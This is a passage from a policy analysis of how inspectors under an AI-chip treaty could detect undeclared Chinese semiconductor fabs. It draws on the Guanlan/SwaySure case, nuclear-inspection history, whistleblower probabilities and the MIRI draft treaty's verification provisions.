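The agreement among these researchers is weaker support than it looks, because Scher co-wrote two of the works and Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their analysis on them. Their claim about frontier chips also leaves out chips that would matter under a strict treaty. SMIC makes 7 nm processors without EUV machines, and Huawei fills data centres with chips of that class. Fujian Jinhua was already making small amounts of high-bandwidth memory in January 2026, although Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three firms make it, all outside China. They acknowledge that researchers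 have not studied active concealment enough and that they themselves did not work out how the United States and China would check each other.

### How well the optimism fits the Chinese fabs

Fabs are large, which is one reason for optimism about finding them. Investigators could easily see the buildings in Guanlan once they knew where to look, but a fab can resemble other industrial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can pick out a medium-sized AI data centre because it has big cooling towers beside a small building. In the United States, they note, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A fab of 30,000 square metres would be in the larger group, where a cooling tower would do little to distinguish it.

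The small number of toolmakers is a better reason for optimism. When Congress asked, all five big toolmakers named SwaySure, PXX and SiEn among their main Chinese customers. But sales totals would not reveal a small fab, so inspectors would have to track individual machines. At the illustrative cost used earlier, foreign equipment for 1,000 wafer starts a month comes to $250 million, or less than 1 percent of what China spent with the five companies in 2024. A fab that small would probably cost more to equip, since it needs at least one of every type of machine, but the sum would still be too small to notice in the totals.

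A fab also needs many workers, any of whom might talk. If *n* people know about a fab and each has a probability *r* of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If 1,000 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If each person's chance is one in ten thousand, the figure is only about 10 percent, or 39 percent over five years. Workforce size therefore says little about the chance of a leak unless we also know how willing people are to talk. China's EUV effort suggests that people are not very willing under present conditions, since it involved thousands of engineers and ran for about six years before the prototype became public. However, many of the engineers may not have known enough to reveal it,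 and foreign intelligence services may have heard about it earlier.

How quickly the press noticed these companies is the least useful evidence that a hidden fab would be found. SwaySure drew attention through its public registration and a famous hire, and a government hiding a fab from treaty inspectors would be unlikely to allow either.

### Fabs that nobody has found

The companies behind the known fabs had little reason to hide their buildings, since they could avoid American export rules by keeping Huawei's name out of their records. They could still apply for permits, recruit openly and invite foreign engineers to install machines. Under a treaty that banned undeclared fabs, the building itself would be evidence of a violation, so a cheating government would have a much stronger motive to hide it.

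The record therefore contains many fabs with concealed customers and no fab whose existence was secret. There may have been no hidden fabs, or investigators may have missed them. Their failure to find one is stronger evidence that none exists if they were likely to find it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has a hidden fab. If investigators had a 50 percent chance of finding it by now, their failure to do so lowers the inspector's estimate to about 5 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent. The known fabs can't show which chance of detection is closer to the truth, because nobody was trying to keep their existence secret.

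Nuclear inspections are a better guide because some governments did build secret plants. Baker reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built theirs while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting their declared sites, and that these inspections alone did not reveal the plants. Iraq came close to building a weapon. The agency's rules then focused on declared sites. Governments strengthened the rules in the 1990s, and Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but hardly any country subject to them is known to have tried to build a bomb.

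The nuclear record could also omit secrets that governments kept successfully. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few. Countries with nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because the weapons deter enemies and bring prestige, and new leaders sometimes expose what their predecessors did. The first reason applies poorly to fabs, because a government gains little deterrence from announcing a secret chip plant and, under a treaty, would probably lose the plant. A change of leadership could still expose a secret fab, but perhaps only after the fab had been making chips for years.

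The EUV laboratory in Shenzhen is the closest Chinese case. It shows that a secret semiconductor project can leak, but it has the same limitation, in that outsiders know about it only because of the leak.

### Guanlan with the evidence removed

The Guanlan plants offer a way to test how much investigators relied on evidence a hidden fab might not leave behind. Each row of the table removes one more kind of evidence than the row above it.

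| Evidence removed | What investigators would lose | What they might still be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | The registered names, and the city's ownership of SwaySure and SiCarrier | Did foreign toolmakers deliver machines to a fab in the area? |
| Foreign tool sales | The best evidence that SwaySure had equipment | Did local officials approve or promote a chip project? |
| Local documents | Official descriptions of the project | Does Huawei sell chips that no known fab could have made? |
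| Products on sale | Chips for a laboratory to take apart | Is there a large new building, and does anyone say that it is a fab? |

Losing the company records would hinder the search most, because investigators would have no names to follow and would have to notice the site among all the other large buildings built around Shenzhen after 2022.

Having no chips to examine would change little, because no laboratory has publicly traced a chip to Guanlan. Local documents have also contributed less than they could have, since no published investigation cites an environmental assessment for the disputed plant.

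After all four steps, investigators would have satellite images and human sources. Only a person who had been inside could say that the building was a fab, and outsiders would have trouble checking that claim. A journalist might not publish on such thin evidence, but a credible witness and a matching building could be enough for a treaty inspector to ask for a visit.

### What a treaty would add

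A treaty would first of all give inspectors a list of declared fabs to compare with what they found. Under the agreement Baker outlines, governments would report the machines that make AI chips as well as the chips themselves. Inspectors could then combine those reports with the toolmakers' records:

missing machines = machines delivered − machines in declared fabs − machines in declared storage − machines verifiably destroyed

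Inspectors could compare the number of chipmaking machines sold to China with the number in declared fabs. If many machines were unaccounted for, inspectors would have reason to suspect an undeclared site before anyone had found the building. Congress obtained lists of the toolmakers' main Chinese customers, but nobody outside China has a matching list of the machines in each fab. The first count would be difficult because Chinese companies have bought machines for decades, and some have resold them or stripped them for parts. It would be most reliable for large machines with serial numbers, particularly lithography systems.

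Comparisons like this have worked in nuclear inspections, where inspectors get a government to make a statement and then check it. Soon after North Korea accepted inspections, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Syria later told the agency that a suspicious purchase was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Huawei and the Shenzhen authorities have never had to tell a foreign inspector what PXW makes.

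Treaty inspectors would also receive secret intelligence. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, and the agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. An AI treaty would probably rely on intelligence agencies just as heavily, and their record on Chinese chips is mixed. American officials knew about SMIC, but the Mate 60 Pro still surprised them.

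To encourage reporting, the MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report a violation, along with their families. Governments would have to offer them asylum, and confidentiality contracts could not stop them from reporting. In the example above, raising each worker's chance of speaking from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand would make a report within a year about six times as likely. But a government that was secretly building a fab might well break its promise to protect whistleblowers too. Asylum would be more dependable because another country would provide it, though the whistleblower would still have to get there.

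Inspection of suspect sites is the most valuable addition. Under the MIRI draft, a government would have to open a suspect site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. A day's notice would seriously weaken a search for a few crates of chips, but it matters much less for a fab, because nobody could empty a cleanroom of hundreds of heavy, delicate machines in a day without the observers noticing. Once inside, inspectors could identify the machines and interview staff, and might settle within days a dispute like the one over Guanlan, which has gone on for more than a year.

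Inspectors might not get inside a suspected fab, however. The MIRI draft requires consensus on the council for each inspection, and the council's two initial members would be China and the United States, so either could block any inspection on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, would instead require 30 votes on a council of 51. A similar rule would make the MIRI draft far more useful against a hidden fab, but China and the United States, whose membership matters most, might then refuse to join.

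The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. That should be enough to follow up good leads, but it rules out visiting every large building that looks like a fab.

Inspectors would have an easier task at declared fabs, where much of the risk may lie. Huali's reported 7 nm line was going into an existing plant, and one of SMIC's linked buildings officially runs only older processes. Baker suggests putting meters on the machines, checking building plans for secret rooms and monitoring what enters and leaves. These measures would address the type of concealment that investigators have found in China, in which a publicly known building has an undisclosed purpose.

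### If China makes the tools

Counting chipmaking machines works well today because most of the records belong to companies outside China. ASML or Lam Research can report what it delivered whether or not Beijing agrees. If a Chinese toolmaker equips a Chinese fab, the toolmaker's and the fab's records are both in China, and the government under inspection could falsify both.

That is already a practical problem if, as The Elec reports, one SwaySure fab uses only SiCarrier's tools.

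A treaty could allow inspections of toolmakers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent. Baker notes that it extended monitoring to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and required Iran to get approval for nuclear-related imports. Inspectors at SiCarrier or Shanghai Aishengna could count machines as they left the factory and check that each arrived at a declared fab. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking components and raw materials, but doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI chips to make this worthwhile.

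The MIRI draft goes much further by requiring the council's consent for any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between two companies in the same country. The United States could therefore veto SiCarrier's sales to a Chinese fab. A separate article restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI chips. China has spent years trying to free its chip industry from this sort of American control, so it would probably demand a lot in return.

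Delay makes the problem worse because inspectors may never be able to count the machines that Chinese toolmakers deliver before a treaty takes effect. Inspectors would probably have the most time with lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind. Scher and Thiergart also worry that, in the longer term, highly capable AI could find new ways to make advanced chips without the monitored supply chain.

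### Proving a breach to other governments

A treaty would make some of the hardest questions about Huawei's fabs irrelevant, including who controls them. Under the MIRI draft, each government is responsible for any company within its territory. If inspectors found an undeclared AI chip fab in Shenzhen, China would be in breach whether Huawei, SwaySure or the city controlled it.

Inspectors might still have to show what the fab made. If a treaty covered only fabs that make AI chips, a government could say that an undeclared plant produced 28 nm chips for cars, and inspectors would face the same dispute that journalists have had over PXW. Requiring every fab above a certain size to be declared would remove that excuse, but it would also cover many ordinary plants. The American trade group counted at least 23 fabs planned or under construction in China in 2023. The MIRI draft covers plants "potentially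 producing AI chips" and leaves the exact definition for later.

The MIRI draft would allow a country to act on "credible evidence", with cyberattacks or even military strikes as a last resort. The council would review such actions afterwards, but the accused country might have a veto there too. In practice, the accuser would also have to persuade other governments to impose sanctions or support anything stronger, when they had not seen its intelligence and might suspect its motives.

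The dispute over a possible EUV machine in China shows how hard it can be to convince other countries when the accuser keeps its evidence secret. Baker suggests that the IAEA is useful even when an intelligence agency already knows about a site, because other countries may believe an international inspector even if they would not believe a rival's spies.

The agency also needs less proof than a court would. It can report a country to the UN Security Council for failing to show that it is complying, even if the agency can't prove that the country is building a bomb. Refusing an inspection can be grounds for a report. Under a similar rule for chips, inspectors who had satellite images and a credible witness, and who were refused entry to a site, could report the country without proving that the site was a fab.
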